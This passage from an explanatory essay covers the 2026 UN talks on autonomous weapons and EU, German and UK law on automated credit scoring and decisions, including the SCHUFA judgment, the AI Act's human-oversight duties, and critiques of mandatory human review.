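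Many states wanted to go further. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to draft a protocol that would bind the states that joined it. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule of 15 days a year in 2027 and 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

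Support from 98 states was not enough because the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the text grew weaker over the final days.

| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
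| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, final text | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation was said to lack instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the United States also opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The final mandate is therefore to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) likewise reports that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be binding.

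Løvold, who favors a treaty, called the result a setback that gives Russia and the United States a veto over binding rules. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward. The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one because its goal is an instrument, rather than elements that an instrument might contain.

Losing the word "negotiate" probably mattered less than the dispute over it suggests. The 2:00 a.m. text already lacked a commitment to a treaty, and it would have kept the consensus rule, so Russia could have blocked the outcome with either wording. The earlier change from "protocol" to "instrument" mattered more, because a protocol would have been legally binding. States that want binding rules could also negotiate them outside the CCW without Russia's or the United States' consent, but those two countries would then be unlikely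 to join.

The agreement does little to bring decision support under new rules. The Swiss foreign ministry describes the planned instrument as one on lethal autonomous weapons systems. If its drafters keep the September definition, the instrument will cover ranking software only when it works with a weapon that can fire without human intervention. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, responded to the outcome by warning about autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle". The definition would exclude much of that AI because it sends its output to people.

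## Data protection and AI law on scores, advice and decisions

The draft rules on autonomous weapons leave out most software that sends its output to a person. European data protection law seemed to have a similar limit until the EU's highest court heard a case about a company that sells credit scores to banks. The company argued that it only supplied information and the banks made the decisions, but the court held that producing a score can itself be a decision.

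### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organizations in the EU use personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's own examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. There are three exceptions:

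- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organization.
- EU or national law authorizes it and provides safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Whenever a decision falls under Article 22, the person also has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

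In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities tried to stop organizations from reading the word "solely" as exempting every decision that a person approves. Under the guidelines, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. But a reviewer can have both and still approve whatever the software recommends. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* argues that partly automated decisions therefore carry many of the same risks of discrimination as fully automated ones. It adds that people may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility.

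### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to pay their debts, based on how others with similar characteristics have behaved. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman, identified as OQ, who was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong.

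SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose which factors it used or how much each counted, because these were trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the decisions about contracts. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score is already an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

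The Court of Justice went through the three conditions in Article 22:

- **There must be a decision.** The Court held that this concept is broad enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness.
- **It must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically from personal data.
- **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

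The Court applied the word "solely" to the production of the score, not to the bank's refusal. A loan officer's involvement therefore does not make the score less automated. Her actions matter only to the third condition, because they affect how strongly the bank relies on the score.

The Court also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score to OQ. The bank might have to, but it generally couldn't, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates scores. Two companies could thus avoid Article 22 by dividing the work. In Zeiser's terms, someone might be accountable for the refusal without anyone being answerable for it.

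The judgment does not release the bank from responsibility, since its refusal may also be an automated decision. Credit scores are still allowed, but when lenders draw strongly on a score, producing it is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. The table shows how the reasoning would apply to four ways a bank might handle low scores.

| What the bank does with a low score | Is the bank's refusal solely automated? | Is the score itself a decision? |
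|---|---|---|
| Software refuses the loan | Yes | Yes |
| An officer signs the refusal without reading the file | Yes, if her signature is a token gesture | Yes |
| An officer reads the file but almost never lends | Probably not | Yes, if the score is what stops her |
| An officer weighs the score with income and savings, and often lends | No | No |

In the third row, a person really does make the final choice, yet Article 22 can still apply to the score.

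### How much reliance should count

The same credit score can count as a decision or as mere information, depending on how a bank uses it. The legal scholar Nathan Genicot points out in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) that this rule is hard to apply, because a credit agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how a bank, landlord or employer will use the score. He suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. US law already requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how anyone later uses the scores.

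The result is less strange morally than legally, because whether an adviser has in effect made someone's decision also depends on what that person does with the advice. But a company needs to know its legal duties in advance, and a disclosure rule could cover all scores without classifying each one as a decision.

The lawyers Boardman and Lölfing question the judgment's factual basis in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*. In their experience, lenders usually agree in their contracts with credit agencies not to rely on the score alone. However, the Wiesbaden court's finding concerned what lenders do, not what they have agreed to do. Boardman and Lölfing also read the judgment narrowly, as covering only advice that weighs heavily in a decision with significant effects.

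Overall agreement between scores and decisions would be a poor measure of how much a bank relies on the scores. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications. It refuses 98 of the 100 applicants who score below its cutoff, and 300 of the other 900 because their incomes are too low. Its decisions match the scores in about 70 percent of cases (98 refusals and 600 loans), but an applicant with a low score is almost certain to be refused.

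Even the 98 refusals don't prove that the score was decisive, since people with low scores may also have low incomes. Comparing applicants who are strong in every other respect would be more informative. If the bank lends to 90% of such applicants with high scores but only 5% of those with low scores, a low score is normally enough to prevent a loan.

This is a better test than asking whether a different score would have changed the result. In a borderline case, a change in the applicant's income or savings might also have changed it, though neither is a decision. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports a stronger finding by the Wiesbaden court, that low scores almost always led lenders to refuse consumer loans even when the loan otherwise seemed worthwhile.

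### What a rejected applicant must prove

The *SCHUFA* judgment left national courts to determine how much a lender had relied on a score, and German courts soon disagreed about the evidence they needed. PayTechLaw reports that the regional court in Leipzig required only an abstract risk that a score had a decisive influence. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth presumed that a business that paid for a score had relied heavily on it, unless SCHUFA could show otherwise. The court awarded the applicant €3,000 for several violations, and SCHUFA said it would appeal.

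Higher regional courts required specific evidence about the individual refusal of credit. OLG München (2025), the higher regional court in Munich, held that Article 22 protects people from automated decisions, not from the creation of a score. These courts also noted that German law requires lenders to consider income and assets. But this duty doesn't show that lenders give those factors much weight, and a rejected applicant cannot see how the bank weighed them.

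On October 21, 2026, Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, took a position between the two. The four people suing SCHUFA had already received letters listing their scores and the types of data behind them. For queries from the same bank, one man's letter gave probabilities ranging from 2.13 to 22.43 percent that he would meet his obligations. It did not explain why they differed, according to *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026).

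The court held that SCHUFA must explain how it calculated a score only if the score was decisive for a decision with significant consequences. The applicant has to prove that it was, but *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the court requires little proof. If SCHUFA sent a business a score and the business turned the applicant down soon afterward, courts will presume that the score was decisive. The cases went back to the court in Dresden, which must decide how detailed an explanation has to be.

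The lawyer Beata Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls this the "lightning and thunder" rule. In the bank example, the rule would initially help all 398 rejected applicants, although 300 of them had scores above the cutoff. That result is crude, but the bank has the records that could correct it, and SCHUFA can ask the bank, its client, for them more easily than a rejected applicant can.

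Hubrig objects to the other half of the ruling, under which people can demand a full explanation only after losing a loan or an apartment, when it may be too late to help. Someone planning to buy a home next year has good reason to ask now. The court's position does follow from the *SCHUFA* judgment, because an unused score has not yet decided anything. The delay is a weakness of making the right to an explanation depend on a decision.

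Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), also interpreted *SCHUFA* narrowly in a June decision. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit rating, and a bad rating could lead it to automatically refuse payment by invoice or installments. The data protection authority ordered the credit agency to explain the rating, and a lower court upheld the order because such ratings were an important factor for the agency's clients. The higher court overturned that ruling because a possible decision about the man was not enough, and the lower court had not established that anyone had made one.

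When OQ's case returned to Wiesbaden, the court there rejected the regulator's view that SCHUFA had told her enough, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

A new German rule on scoring took effect on November 20, 2026. It is meant to give credit scores the legal authorization that one of Article 22's exceptions requires. Bitkom (2026), a German digital industry association, supported that aim but objected that a draft banned all use of address data. Treating a score as a decision thus led Germany to regulate the data that goes into it, whereas a requirement that a bank officer approve each refusal would have left that data unregulated.

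### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies less on the difference between advice and decisions. It imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit, public benefits and courts. Software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates counts as high-risk even if a recruiter makes every decision. AI that calculates people's credit scores does too. The classification depends mainly on the system's intended purpose. This avoids the problem Genicot raised, because a provider does not have to know how strongly each client will rely on the output.

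Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system.

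The organization using the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. It can apply when a human made the decision based on the system's output, so it covers some cases that Article 22 leaves out.

Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual for a statute, but awareness of the bias may not help much. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI output, and errors in the AI's recommendations still lowered their scores. Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors the overseer must catch.

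A system in one of the listed fields can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. A system can qualify by performing only "a preparatory task" for an assessment. The Act's examples include software that translates documents or indexes and searches files. The provider must document why the exemption applies.

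The Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's defense that its credit score was merely a preparatory act. A broad exemption for preparatory work in the AI Act would have revived that defense. The Act prevents this by treating a listed system as high-risk whenever it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance, reliability or behavior. A tool that ranks job applicants by merit therefore cannot be exempt as preparatory.

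A tool that ranks documents might qualify for the exemption. If a judge's search software puts a police report first and a witness's retraction on the third page of results, research on search engines suggests that the judge is much less likely to see the retraction, even though the software has not evaluated the defendant. Whether the exemption applies should then depend on whether the ordering materially influences the judgment, which a provider may underestimate when it assesses its own product.

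The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The same package would loosen Article 22 of the GDPR by letting a company rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision.

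### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can also specify by regulation which kinds of case do or do not meet the test.

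The new wording puts into the statute what European regulators had said in guidelines. An officer who signs refusals without reading them would presumably fail the test. The case is harder if she reads each file but almost always follows the score, because her reading counts in the bank's favor while the large role of profiling counts against it. The test concerns the bank's decision, whereas the *SCHUFA* judgment also made the credit agency responsible. British courts may take that judgment into account but don't have to follow it.

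The British test matters less than its European counterpart because the 2025 Act also relaxed the restrictions on automated decisions. Organizations can now automate most significant decisions if they inform the person, let them comment on and contest the result, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data, and would still matter to version D of the treatment example, in which the pump delivers a drug without anyone's approval.

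Companies could respond to either test by adding paperwork. PayTechLaw advises banks that want to avoid Article 22 to document a broad assessment, possibly including human involvement, in which the score plays only a supporting role. A bank could follow that advice by changing how its officers decide or by changing only what they write down.

### Does a duty of human review do any good?

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green argues that such rules can make matters worse. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are often unable to perform the oversight expected of them. As a result, he argues, the policies legitimize flawed systems, because an agency can answer objections to an algorithm by pointing to the person who reviews its output. The policies also let agencies and software companies shift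 blame to that person, who becomes a moral crumple zone.

Green would put the burden on the institution instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The evidence on human review is more mixed than Green's first criticism suggests. Judges often overrode risk tools, and in the mid-Atlantic city a minority of them did better than the tool. But most did worse, so this evidence gives lawmakers little reason to assume that review will help. The concern about legitimacy is harder to answer. If a bank's scoring model is biased, having an officer approve its results doesn't fix the model, and may persuade a regulator that someone has dealt with the problem.

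Markus Langer and colleagues argued in 2025 that regulators who require evidence that oversight works have to choose between checklists and experiments, both of which are unsatisfactory. A checklist is cheap, but it can confirm that a reviewer has an override button and a training certificate without showing whether she catches errors. Experiments can measure that, but they are expensive, and their results may not hold for another workplace or a later version of the software. Standards such as "effective" oversight are also hard to define in measurable terms.

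An experiment to measure how many errors reviewers catch could require thousands of files. Suppose a regulator plants 20 errors among a bank's files and the reviewers catch 14, or 70 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 85 percent, so the regulator could not be confident that the reviewers catch even half of all errors. If they caught 140 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 63 to 76 percent. But if only one file in 100 contained a planted error, so that reviewers did not come to expect them, the larger test would require 20,000 files.

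The best reply to Green is that people can reconsider a result when the person it affects objects, which is more useful than approving every result in advance. OQ believed that some of SCHUFA's data about her were wrong. An applicant who can show that a debt belongs to someone with the same name gives the officer information that the software never had. The officer can correct that mistake without being better than the model at predicting repayment.

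Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 20 of them because of someone else's debt. If 10 of the 20 complain and send proof, an officer can correct those cases without rereading the other 990 files, and she starts with a specific reason to doubt the score. Review on request avoids some of the fatigue and deference to the score that weaken review when officers must approve every decision. Article 22 already gives people this kind of review when a company relies on the contract or consent exception.

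A right to human review does nothing for the 10 who don't complain, and people can't complain about a debt recorded by mistake if nobody tells them it counted against them. The right is therefore much more useful when it comes with the explanation OQ was seeking. The bank still has to test its model, because an applicant can point out an error in her own file but can't see that the model underrates everyone in her neighborhood.
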